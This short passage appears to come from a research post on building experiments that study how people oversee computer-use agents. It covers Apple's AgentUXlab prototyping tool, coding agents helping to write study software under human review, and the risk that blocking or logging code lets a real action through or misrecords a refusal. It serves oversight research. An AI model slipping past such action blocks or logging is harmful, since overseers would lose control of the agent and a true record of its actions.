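Apple has released the code for AgentUXlab, a tool for designing, building and running prototypes of agent interfaces. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* describes how the tool's designers reviewed 11 agents, interviewed eight practitioners and then tested the tool with 14 people. That study was about how people make prototypes, so a team planning an oversight experiment should check whether the tool can randomly assign participants to different designs and record when they intervene.

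Coding agents can now do part of the remaining work. Yan used Claude Code and Codex to help write the study's web application and analysis scripts, then reviewed the code and checked the reported statistics against the participants' records. The development estimates above could therefore be too high. The code that blocks actions and records interventions needs particularly careful testing, because a fault could let a real action through or record a participant's refusal as an approval.
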